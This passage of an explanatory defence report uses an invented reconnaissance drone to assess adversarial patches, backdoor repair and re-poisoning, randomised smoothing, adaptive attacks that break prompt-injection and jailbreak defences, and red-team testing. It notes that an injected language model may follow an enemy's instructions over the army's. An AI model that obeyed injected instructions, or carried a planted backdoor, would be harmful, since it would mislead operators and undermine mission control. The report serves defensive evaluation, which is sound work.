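4. Take the next batch and search again, because the new weights have different weak points.

With a seven-step search, each adjustment of the weights takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues also tried a one-step search, which takes much less computation. When they allowed larger alterations, the network learned to resist only the alterations this search produced and had no resistance to a stronger attack.

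A network can also be too small for this kind of training. Very small networks trained against the strong search learned to give the same answer to every picture, although ordinary training worked on them. This could be a problem for the reconnaissance drone, whose model has to run on a small onboard computer.

The search may also miss the worst change. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures and found that it ended at very similar losses every time. This is good evidence, though not proof, that a much worse change would be hard to find.

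An adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, correctly classified 45.8 percent of images altered by the strongest attack tested. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range. Under a slightly weaker attack, the network's accuracy depended on which network the attacker used to prepare the altered images.

| Network the attacker used | Accuracy of the defended network |
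|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 87.3% |
| An ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| A separate copy with adversarial training | 64.2% |
| The defended network itself | 50.0% |

Keeping the weights secret made a difference of 14 percentage points here, compared with 10 for RAND's undefended classifier. An enemy that trained its stand-in model in the ordinary way would achieve almost nothing. But a competent enemy will guess that the army uses adversarial training and will train its stand-in the same way, so 64.2 percent is the safer figure for planning.

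### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The same network design reached 95.2 percent clean accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues lowered clean accuracy by about 8 percentage points. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for all 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended image classifiers with a standard set of attacks. The table gives the most robust model in each of three tests and the average loss of clean accuracy across all models in that test.

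| Test and limit | Best model, clean | Best model, under attack | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

Bunzel calculated the losses by comparing each model with an ordinarily trained model of the same design. On the two CIFAR tests, though not on ImageNet, he often had to use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

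On CIFAR-10, the gap between clean and robust accuracy has shrunk from 41.5 points in 2017 to 18.3, a large fall in P(E|H). The clean accuracy of defended models has also improved, from an average of 25 points below the best ordinary model on ImageNet in 2019 to 14 points below in 2024.

Progress since then is hard to judge, because the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. *NADD* (2026) reports a new ImageNet record in both clean and robust accuracy. It uses purification, in which a second network adds noise to each picture and reconstructs it before the classifier processes it. The developers measured the record themselves, and defences often do worse when others test them.

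Whether defending a model is worth the loss of accuracy on clean pictures depends on how often attacks occur. If an ordinary model gets 95.2 percent of clean pictures and none of the attacked ones right, while a defended model gets 87.3 percent and 45.8 percent right, the defended model is more accurate overall only when more than about 15 percent of the pictures contain an attack. For the best defended CIFAR-10 model from 2024, compared with the best ordinary model, which gets 99.5 percent of clean pictures right, the threshold is about 7 percent.

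Attacks may be rarer than that even when P(H) is high. The drone in the invented case meets a patch on 60 missions in 100, but if the patch is in view for 5 percent of the frames on those missions, only 3 percent of all frames contain it. The ordinary model would then label more frames correctly but could still lose more missions, because the enemy will put its patches on the vehicles it most wants to hide. A programme should therefore compare the two models by missions lost rather than frames labelled correctly.

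Developers can also accept less protection to preserve accuracy. In tests on robots, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) found that ordinary training gave the best accuracy but no robustness. Training against small input changes gave some robustness and kept accuracy at 80 percent or more. Larger models lost less accuracy, and the paper suggests that still larger ones might lose none.

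### Randomised smoothing

Tests of robust accuracy show only that particular attacks failed. The survey *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes such tests from mathematical verification. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change to an input that fools the model, while verification proves a lower bound.

The best-known way to get such a proof for a large network is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much it can guarantee. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the ordinary model on all of them, and gives the most common label as its answer. If one label wins clearly, no small change to the original picture can alter the result. The certified radius R is the size of change up to which this holds:

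R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability that the model gives a noisy copy the winning label, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

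The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel's brightness, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

The proof works because changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the model's answers on the two can't differ much. Cohen and colleagues found the arrangement of answers that would make the winning label lose the most support. With only two labels, a change of size d can lower that label's share from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) at worst. In the example, a change of 0.3 could lower the share from 90 to 75 percent, and a change of 0.64 could lower it to 50 percent, where the label might lose. The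 proof assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to a model of any size or design.

Stronger noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius on ImageNet:

| Radius | Clean accuracy | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

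Smoothing has since improved in small steps. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level from picture to picture, because no single level suits both small and large radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8 to 92.0 percent, but on handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify than photographs.

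Computing time is a further obstacle. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture, using 100,000 noisy copies. At that speed, certifying an hour of the drone's video at 30 frames a second would take 137 days. Answering without a certificate took 0.15 seconds per picture with 100 copies, which is still too slow for that video. The system also gave no answer for 12 percent of pictures.

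An attacker can exploit this option to decline. Cohen and colleagues note that a change just inside the certified radius can make the top two labels almost tie, so the system often gives no answer. The guarantee still holds because the system hasn't given a wrong label, but a missing output is also a model error, as when a drone doesn't report a passing column of tanks.

### Why patches and new objects fall outside the guarantee

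A certificate covers changes of limited size to one picture. *Position* (2025) points out that it doesn't show whether the label is correct or whether someone has already altered the picture. If a patch makes the smoothed model label a tank as a bus, the system may certify "bus" with a large radius. *Position* warns that certificates may therefore give users a false sense of security.

A patch usually changes a picture far more than the certified radius allows. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, a roof decal two metres wide covered about 36 pixels. Changing 36 pixels by half their range gives a change of size 3.0, almost five times the radius in the example above. If the drone flies lower and the patch fills 2,500 pixels, the same alteration has size 25. The proof doesn't cover changes this large, though the model might still give the right label.

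The guarantee also doesn't cover new objects, such as an inflatable tank or a truck with an unfamiliar body, because images of them aren't slightly altered versions of pictures that the model labels correctly. The system can certify that its label for the inflatable tank is stable, but that label may well be "tank", which is wrong.

Researchers have developed separate certificates for patches. A common approach covers different parts of the picture in turn and compares the model's answers, since at least one cover will hide the whole patch. *CertMask* (2025) calculates a set of covers that guarantees this wherever the patch is, but leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) avoids the need to know the patch's size and shape, and checked the whole ImageNet validation set in 1,048 seconds, but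 its experiments used only single square patches.

These limits matter in the field because a patch's size in pixels changes with the drone's height, and an enemy can lay two patches as easily as one. Patch certificates are promising research, but a commander cannot yet count on them to protect the drone.

### Repairing a backdoored model

Completely removing a backdoor lowers susceptibility, but many repairs seem to leave the backdoor in the weights and only stop it from changing the output, which lowers P(E|H).

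*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) divides repair methods into two groups. Some look for the neurons (the network's small computing units) that carry the backdoor, then delete or retrain them. One such method flags neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, and another flags those that react strongly to small adversarial changes. Others retrain the whole network to weaken any backdoor without locating it.

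Developers usually don't know the trigger, which makes repair harder. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs an artificial trigger from the model's behaviour, then edits the weights until that trigger stops working. A small edit was enough in about 71 percent of the settings tested. In the rest, which mainly involved triggers spread across the whole picture, the method falls back on retraining with clean data.

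The usual check on a repair measures how often the trigger still works and how accurate the model is on clean pictures. Both measurements can mislead. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports a repaired model on which the trigger never worked. The researchers then trained it on five poisoned examples, and after a single pass the trigger worked every time. The same training did not make the trigger work on a model that had never had the backdoor, so the repaired model must have kept most of what it learned when the backdoor was planted.

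Other re-poisoning tests gave similar results. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore backdoors in models repaired by older methods, including deleting neurons. Models repaired by the paper's own method resisted re-poisoning for longer. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), the trigger worked only 12.5 percent of the time after a model repaired by the best method was re-poisoned. The paper also warns that thorough removal often lowers clean accuracy.

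An enemy that knows about an old backdoor could realistically re-poison the drone's model by getting the trigger into the footage used for the next update. However, the further training in the experiment used only the five examples, and a real update would mix them with thousands of clean pictures. The backdoor might then return more slowly or not at all.

Average clean accuracy can hide damage from the repair. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing accuracy before and after the repair for each class separately. If missile launchers make up 5 percent of the drone's test pictures and accuracy on them falls from 90 to 70 percent, the average drops by only one point. A developer could accept that loss without knowing that the drone had become worse at recognising missile launchers.

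### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and designs the attack to get round it. Developers have repeatedly announced strong defences after testing them only against existing attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how other researchers then defeated many such defences with adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner got past all ten methods they tested for detecting altered pictures. Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine defences from a single conference in 2018. Those seven had made it hard for the usual attack to search for a damaging change, but many such changes still existed. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined.

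Defences for language models have followed the same course. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers re-tested published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules). For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, whereas the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

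An error of this size would ruin an estimate of P(K). In the invented drone case, a P(E|H) of 0.05 gives a P(K) of 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.6, or about 2 percent. If the true P(E|H) is 0.9, P(K) is about 32 percent.

Standard tests expose many overstated claims of robustness, but they miss some. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench uses, most were over 10 points less robust than their developers had reported. But AutoAttack is the same for every model, so a defence can do well against it without being strong. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes a family of defences that add meaningless classes to the model. Standard attacks push the model into one of these classes and count this as a success, although it does the defended system no harm. An attack that aims for a real wrong class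 is much more effective, so the standard tests badly overestimate these defences.

A sound evaluation states what the attacker knew. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports figures only for attackers who know the defence they face, and identifies the one defence that was not tested with an adaptive attack for lack of resources. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tests a layered defence for language models that answer from a collection of documents, and finds that an attacker who has only read the defence's specification can defeat it. An army that publishes its requirements or buys from a supplier with a detailed website should assume that the enemy has read them.

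Full-knowledge tests can overestimate the model's vulnerability to a particular enemy, who may have only a rough stand-in for the model and one chance to place a patch. They can also underestimate it, because somebody may later find a better attack. A programme could reasonably report P(E|H) for both a well-informed and a poorly informed enemy, as long as it doesn't present the lower figure as the result.

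### Are models inherently fragile?

Many defences have been broken, which could mean that models are inherently fragile and that only keeping attacks out can work. Jatho and Kroll (2022) make the case for fragility in *Artificial Intelligence*, a prize-winning essay in the US Naval Institute's magazine. They cite research suggesting that openness to deception may be "an unavoidable characteristic of the methods used", and add that models trained to handle one kind of image distortion do not get better at handling others. Mądry and colleagues saw something similar on handwritten digits, where accuracy fell sharply once the changes went slightly beyond the limit used in training.

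Jatho and Kroll compare deception of AI with camouflage, which armies have faced for centuries. They see keeping attacks out as only part of the answer, and also ask for doctrine and surrounding systems that keep decisions sound when deception succeeds.

The evidence on image classifiers doesn't support the stronger conclusion either. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and its successors have raised robust accuracy from almost nothing to 75 percent against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent however large the models become, and estimates from a small experiment that people level off there too. Perfect accuracy may be impossible partly because some attacks change a picture so much that it no longer shows the original object, and no model should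 be expected to label it correctly. But the paper considers it impractical to get anywhere near 90 percent just by building larger models.

There is less evidence about the attacks that matter most to the drone. RAND's radar test is encouraging because retraining restored almost all the accuracy lost to metal reflectors, but an enemy could respond with reflectors of a different shape. Developers can probably lower P(E|H) for each kind of patch or decoy that soldiers capture, but they will have to keep doing so as the enemy changes them.

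A defense that only tries to keep attacks out would fail, because the drone's camera has to record whatever the enemy puts in front of it. Even a modest improvement in the model therefore helps. In the invented example, halving P(E|H) prevents as many losses as halving the number of missions in which the drone encounters a patch.

For language models, the pessimists have a much stronger case. If adaptive attackers succeed more than 90 percent of the time, planners should assume a P(E|H) close to 1 for any prompt injection that reaches the drone's ground station. Authenticating senders doesn't help with captured documents, so an army that wants summaries of them will have to depend on the operator to check each summary against the original.

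## Vulnerability of the whole system: when a wrong output loses the mission

A model error loses the mission only if the rest of the system fails to correct it in time. If the reconnaissance drone's model labels a tank as a bus, for example, another sensor or the operator may correct the mistake before it reaches the commander. P(K|E) is the probability that a model error results in a kill, meaning the loss of the mission. It depends on the drone's other sensors, the software around the model, the operator, and how quickly the system can recover.

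Bryant lists six concepts for withstanding a cyber attack: separation, redundancy with diversity, malfunction suppression, capability recovery, removal of components, and shielding. Engineers can adapt each for AI.

### Separation

Separating two components keeps one hit from disabling both. For an aircraft's computers, Bryant suggests separate networks, which are expensive, or virtualisation, in which one physical computer runs several simulated ones. The hypervisor, the program that manages the simulated computers, is a weak point because an attacker who controls it controls all of them.

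Either arrangement would help protect the drone against tampering. If the drone stores a backup model in a separate partition, altering the main model's weights leaves the backup's unchanged. But neither helps against a patch on a truck roof, because both models receive the same frame. To counter the patch, the army needs a separate view, for example from a second drone flying off to one side, where a roof patch is less likely to work.

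### Redundancy and shared errors

Suppose a second model checks the first, and each fails on 20 percent of hits. The probability that both fail is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails | first fails)

If each model fails on 20 percent of hits and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of hits. If the same attack always fools both models, both fail on 20 percent, and the second model adds cost but no protection. If the second model fails in 60 percent of the cases where the first does, both fail on 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percent.

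Published measurements of shared errors between models in military service are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on whether attacks transfer between models. The table compares the damage to a target model from attacks designed on that model and from attacks designed on a stand-in. Damage means lost accuracy in the first three rows and, for the decals, the increase in failure rate over a plain decal.

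| Experiment | Designed on the target | Designed on a stand-in | Share that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's small classifier, attacker with no inside knowledge | 65 points | 55 points | 85% |
| Mądry and colleagues, both networks adversarially trained | 37 points | 23 points | 62% |
| Mądry and colleagues, stand-in trained in the ordinary way | 37 points | 1 point | 3% |
| Shrestha and colleagues' decals, first model | 15 points | 6 points | 40% |
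| Shrestha and colleagues' decals, related model | 5.6 points | 3.2 points | 57% |

These shares are only a rough guide to how often two models fail together, but they suggest that similar models share between two fifths and most of their errors under attack. If each model fails 20 percent of the time, both would fail together about 8 to 17 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent if their failures were independent.

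Training the two models differently can greatly reduce the errors they share, as the 3 percent figure suggests. But an enemy with copies of both could look for one pattern that fools both, so diversity helps most while the enemy knows about only one of them. The models also need different training pictures, or the same poisoned photographs could affect both. However, RAND found that dividing one collection among three models made each weaker.

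A different type of sensor is probably a better second check than another model on the same camera. A printed patch may show no distinct pattern on a heat camera, which would still detect the truck's warm engine. An inflatable tank would look cold unless the enemy heated it. The enemy has to control both the truck's appearance and its temperature to fool both sensors. The two sensors can still fail together in thick smoke, or if an attacker tampers with the software that combines their results.

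That software needs a rule for disagreements, and the rule determines which kind of error redundancy prevents. Suppose two independent detectors each miss a disguised vehicle 20 percent of the time. If the system reports a vehicle when either detector finds one, it misses 4 percent. If it requires both to find one, it misses 36 percent, because the enemy has to fool only one detector. If each detector also mistakes 20 percent of decoys for vehicles, the system accepts 36 percent of decoys under the first rule and 4 percent under the second. Three independent detectors with the same error rates, deciding by majority vote, would make about 10 percent errors of each kind.

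*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* warns that even valid outputs from separate components may conflict once a larger system combines them. For example, a heat camera may detect two engines where an ordinary camera shows one vehicle towing another.

### Fallbacks and limits on actions

As a cheaper form of diversity, Bryant suggests keeping several versions of the software in one avionics box. The backup could be an older or stripped-down version that loads automatically when the system detects a failure. Designers must make sure an attacker cannot easily overwrite the backup.

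Last year's vehicle detector would be a poor backup against patches, since it probably learned from many of the same pictures as the current one. A simpler program might do better by comparing successive frames, correcting for the drone's own movement, and marking anything that has moved, because a roof patch doesn't hide movement. This fallback would miss parked vehicles and could not tell a tank from a tractor, but it would show the operator where to look.

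Barnett says that graceful degradation, a gradual loss of function instead of sudden failure, must be "baked in", and that redundancy must be part of the design. He also recommends using the same measures, where possible, whatever the cause of the problem. For example, a motion detector that takes over in haze could also take over when the operator suspects an adversarial patch.

Malfunction suppression limits the harm a misbehaving component can do. One form is a fixed rule about what each component may do. Bryant says, for example, that a radar altimeter, which measures height, should probably never reprogram an aircraft's weapons management system. On the drone, a similar rule would let the vehicle detector draw boxes but not change the route, and let the ground station's language model draft a summary but not send it. Software outside the model has to enforce the rule, because a model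 following an enemy's injected instructions may ignore the army's instructions.

Limits on actions matter most for the language model, since planners should assume that a prompt injection will nearly always work. If the model can only write drafts, a successful injection produces a false summary, which the operator may catch, but if it can also command the drone, the same injection could send the drone home. The agentic AI paper lists executable runtime constraints (limits that software enforces while the system runs) among the few claims that testers may be able to support for agentic systems once the methods mature. These constraints would not prevent an injection from producing a false summary.

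The other form of malfunction suppression is to cut off, ignore or shut down a component once it misbehaves. If the drone turns off its detector whenever it sees a suspicious pattern, an enemy can disable the detector with a few cheap posters. The Department of Defense requires testers to report any harm that defensive actions themselves cause to operations, as well as any response set off by a false alarm. Shutting off the detector makes sense only if a fallback or an operator can take over.

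### Removing and shielding components

Removing a component is the simplest of the six concepts. Bryant asks whether a combat aircraft in flight should ever have an open data connection, and whether it is worth downloading maintenance data before landing. He adds that removal can save a lot of money, but only early in a programme.

The obvious component to remove from the drone system is the language model. An operator who already knows what the drone has found could write the summary in a few minutes, and prompt injection would no longer threaten the ground station. If the army wants to keep the model, it could remove the model's connection to the drone's controls. Removing the model or its access to outside messages reduces susceptibility because it closes an attack path, whereas removing its connection to the controls reduces vulnerability because an attack can still reach the model but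 can do less. Bryant classifies all removal as reducing vulnerability, although his main reason for removing components, that something absent cannot be an attack pathway, is about susceptibility.

Shielding protects sound components from compromised ones. In an aircraft, it includes hardware that makes it difficult for malicious software to run. In an AI-enabled system, errors can also spread through data. If the drone's model labels footage for the next round of training, an adversarial patch that fools it may cause the next model to learn the same mistake. Developers can set aside footage from suspicious missions until a person has checked the labels. Units that receive the language model's summaries need a similar precaution, because their own AI might treat a machine-written guess as a confirmed sighting.

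### The operator as a safeguard

Operators catch some errors, but they also tend to defer to machines. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system and warn that it can weaken a user's control over an AI system.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured this tendency in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, the first experiment's 135 participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or ally symbols. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the advice was random, and nobody told them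 which answers were right.

Participants' first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time. They almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed. When it disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases, and accuracy fell to 53.8 percent. They reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 percent of these cases. Those who held to their answer had been more confident in it from the start.

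These results allow an estimate of the effect of wrong advice. Because the disagreements were random, first answers should have been right about 72 percent of the time whether or not the robot disagreed. The reported figures imply that when it disagreed, people gave up about 53 percent of their correct answers and about 72 percent of their wrong ones. After wrong advice, including cases in which the robot confirmed a mistake, the final answer was wrong about 66 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent without advice.

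On the same figures, the robot would have had to be right about two thirds of the time for its advice to raise accuracy. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a similar threshold from earlier research, about 70 to 75 percent reliability, below which aids may do more harm than good. Before retraining, the drone's model in the invented case makes an error on half of the missions with a patch. Operators who know that patches are in use might therefore do better to search the most important roads themselves and ignore the model's boxes there. They could not search everything themselves, which is why the army uses the model.

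The robot experiment probably overstates the problem for a drone operator, because participants had only their memory of a brief image, while an operator can replay the video. The researchers also did not intend the task to model real targeting. Results are better in medicine, where doctors have the original evidence in front of them, but still worrying. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent, the error led to unnecessary drugs. A ground station should therefore show the original frame next to the model's label and give the operator time to look at it.

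### Why plausible errors get through

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes incorrect advice, which triggers automation bias, from missing advice, where the problem is complacency, or monitoring the system too little.

If the ground station's screen goes blank, the operator can see that something is wrong and start searching by hand, but a plausible wrong label gives no such warning. The operator can find the error only by repeating the work the model is there to save. The confidence score may not help either. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable model can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar input, while a busy clinician stops considering alternatives.

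A missed tank is a plausible error even though its detection box is missing, because a frame with no boxes looks like a frame of an empty road. The same article reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine classifies a case as normal. An enemy may therefore gain more from a patch that hides a tank than from one that makes it look like a bus.

Designers can make some plausible errors appear to the operator as gaps in the search. When the two sensors disagree or the model's confidence drops, the software could mark the area as unsearched instead of showing it as empty. But if it does this too often, the operator will have to search most of the area by hand or will start to ignore the warnings.

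A better model can also make its operators less careful. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people caught more failures when a system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once, affects experts as well as beginners, and persists despite simple practice. Suppose retraining halves the drone's P(E|H) from 0.5 to 0.25, but the operators relax and P(K|E) rises from 0.6 to 0.8. P(K|H) then falls from 0.30 to 0.20, instead of the 0.15 the developers would expect.

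Official policy still relies on human judgement. DoD's *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires that weapon systems let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgement over the use of force. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the reconnaissance drone, even though the drone's report may lead to a strike. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* argues that an operator's presence does not guarantee oversight, because agents that adapt and delegate work are harder to follow and leave less time to intervene. It describes Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched in June 2026, as a capability in which AI agents scan intelligence and present commanders with options. A commander choosing among such options may never learn of one that the agents omitted because of a poisoned source.

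Good estimates of P(K|E) will take time. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that the department's models and measures of how people work with autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature.

### Recovering during and after a mission

Recovery starts with detection. The operator or the software then isolates the affected component, and the system rolls back to a known good version. If none exists, developers have to retrain the model. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, the test manual for AI-enabled systems, covers most of these stages. It requires test organisations to support monitoring of systems in service, including automatic alerts, ways to disengage the AI, and the ability to revert to earlier versions or safer modes.

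Rollback can be quick. Bryant points out that memory is fairly cheap, so an aircraft could carry clean software, a previous version, or a basic version just good enough to get home. The backup could run in the background throughout the flight, ready to take over automatically or on the pilot's command.

Fast detection usually matters more than fast rollback. Suppose a drone flies for 90 minutes, and altered weights start causing errors at minute 30. If an automatic check finds the change after 5 minutes and reloading a signed copy of the weights takes 2 minutes, the drone has 53 minutes left to search. If the operator needs 50 minutes to notice that the reports are odd, it has 8 minutes left. If nobody notices until the next day, the reload comes too late to help that mission.

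Rollback also works much better against some attacks than others. The recovery times in the table are rough estimates, because measured times for military AI are hard to find.

| Attack | Does an earlier version help? | During the mission | After the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | Yes, if the copy is intact | Reload a signed copy, in seconds or minutes | Find out how the attacker got in |
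| Backdoor from poisoned data | Only if developers trained it before the poison arrived | Switch to a fallback that works differently, in seconds | Remove the data and retrain, in days or weeks |
| Patch on a truck | Rarely, since the weights have not changed | Use another sensor or angle, in minutes | Retrain on captured patches, in days or weeks |
| Prompt injection | No, since the weights have not changed | Delete the message and the model's later drafts, then start again, in minutes | Restrict what the model may read and do |

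An older version is also based on older data about the enemy. If the enemy has repainted its tanks since developers trained that version, rolling back may stop one kind of error and cause another.

Retraining nearly always takes longer than a mission, so it mainly protects later ones. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) write in *Software-Defined Defence* that armies buy hardware over decades and patch software every few weeks or months, while updates to AI models can take hours. Hours may be enough to retrain a small vehicle detector, but soldiers first have to bring back the adversarial patch or footage of it, and people have to label the new images. Testers then have to check the retrained model.

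Barnett makes a similar division for aircraft between mitigation, which happens during the attack and must work in a "tactically relevant" time, and recovery, which happens afterwards across the fleet and must work in an "operationally relevant" time. For the drone, switching to the heat camera would be mitigation and issuing a retrained model would be recovery.

### Whether recoverability is a third term

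DoD (2024), the general instruction on operational and live-fire testing, includes recovery in two definitions. It lists recoverability separately from susceptibility and vulnerability, and defines it as the ability to restore lost function during or after the mission, including how long this takes and how much function is regained. But its definition of vulnerability also includes a lack of "component and system capability recovery", along with a lack of redundancy, separation, malfunction suppression or shielding. An evaluator who followed both definitions could credit the same backup model twice.

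Bryant's categories overlap in the same way. He counts recovery in flight as a way to reduce vulnerability, but one of his backup slides lists recoverability separately. Most of the examples on that slide are work done on the ground: forensics, rapid software development, and managing known flaws.

Making recoverability a third factor in the formula would not change the expected losses. If D means that a hit has taken away a function the mission needs, and R means that the system restores it in time, then, ignoring other ways to lose the mission:

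P(K|H) = P(D|H) × (1 − P(R|D))

With P(D|H) at 0.5 and P(R|D) at 0.4, P(K|H) is 0.30. The formula only splits vulnerability into smaller parts, which may help an engineer decide whether to work on the backup or the main model. Withstanding a hit already covers recovery in time to save the mission, because the definition includes the word "eventually".

P(K|H) does not measure recovery after the mission. Two fleets could have the same P(K|H) and both stop flying when their armies discover a backdoor, but one might return to service in 2 days and the other in 30. In a 60-day campaign, the second fleet would lose half of its flying days, although none of the cancelled missions would count as a kill. An army should therefore report recovery time alongside P(H) and P(K|H), without multiplying it into either.

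The Department of Defense already requires most of the necessary data. Testers must report how long recovery takes, whether it restores full or reduced capability, and whether the attack also affected the backups. If a model has to be retrained, recovery time should include the time it takes for testers to approve the new version and for the drones to load it, because the fleet is either grounded or flying with the old version until then.

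## Testing susceptibility and vulnerability separately

P(H) and P(K|H) require different tests. To estimate P(H), a red team (people who play the enemy) starts outside the system and tries to get a malicious mechanism into what the model processes. To estimate P(K|H), testers put the mechanism there themselves and watch what happens to the mission. The plan described earlier, to fire a missile into a running jet engine, was for the second kind of test.

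The designs in the table adapt aircraft and cyber practice to the reconnaissance drone.

| Attack | Test of P(H) | Test of P(K\|H) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on a truck | The red team lays patches in an exercise area, and crews plan and fly missions as usual | Testers lay patches where the drone is certain to see them |
| Poisoned training data | The red team submits harmless, secretly marked photographs to the developers' sources | Testers train a separate copy of the model on poisoned photographs, then show it the trigger |
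| Altered weights | The red team tries to get a changed file past the signature check | Testers load altered weights directly onto a test drone |
| Prompt injection | The red team tries to get a harmless marked message into the language model's input | Testers put an injection into the input and see whether the operator catches the false summary |

### Starting outside the system

In the patch test, crews should choose their own routes and heights, because these choices affect P(H). The testers know where every patch lay, so they can search the footage afterwards and find the harmless hits that are missing from records of real operations.

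P(H) is the red team's success rate multiplied by the probability that the enemy attacks, because the red team attacks on every mission and an enemy may not. Suppose that in testing the team gets a patch into view on 75 of 100 missions, and intelligence staff expect the enemy to use patches on 80 percent of missions. P(H) is then 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6.

Marked photographs show whether developers accept pictures from strangers, and they do not harm the model. But a filter that looks for triggers would find none in these photographs, so this test may make the defence look weaker than it is. Testers can correct for this by running real poisoned photographs through a separate copy of the filter.

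A red team also has less time and freedom than an enemy. It cannot bribe a real contractor or post poisoned photographs on a public site where other people would download them. The Department of Defense's survivability manual lets testers use a white card, a simulated event that replaces an attack too expensive or impractical to carry out. For example, a referee could hand the red team a card stating that a labeller has taken a bribe. The test then measures only whether the false labels get past the developers' checks. An analyst who counts this as a complete success for the red team will overestimate P(H), because the labeller might have refused the bribe.

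Cyber testers must also attack from every starting position in the manual that applies to the system. The three positions are no access, both physical and virtual access, and virtual access alone. A red team that starts with a password skips much of the attack, so testers need to report its results separately. The list omits physical access without a password, which an enemy would have after finding a crashed drone.

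### Placing the attack inside

Every attacked mission in the second test includes a hit, so testers don't have to wait for the red team to succeed. Testers also need missions without an attack, because reconnaissance missions fail for many other reasons. If the drone fails on 10 of 100 missions without an attack and on 40 of 100 with one, the attack accounts for about 30 failures, and P(K|H) is about 0.3 instead of 0.4.

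The operators should not know which missions include an attack. Operators who expect a patch will check the video more carefully than usual, so the test will underestimate P(K|E), the chance that a model error loses the mission.

The hits also have to resemble those an enemy would achieve. If testers lay a clean patch flat in bright sunlight directly under the flight path, P(K|H) will probably be too high, because many real patches would be dirty, tilted or half in shadow. The survivability manual calls the evaluation of susceptibility "critical to informing vulnerability testing and engagement conditions". For the drone, this means running the red team's test first, recording the height, angle and light for each hit, and reproducing those conditions in the vulnerability test. If the red team never gets a hit, the testers have to guess the conditions.

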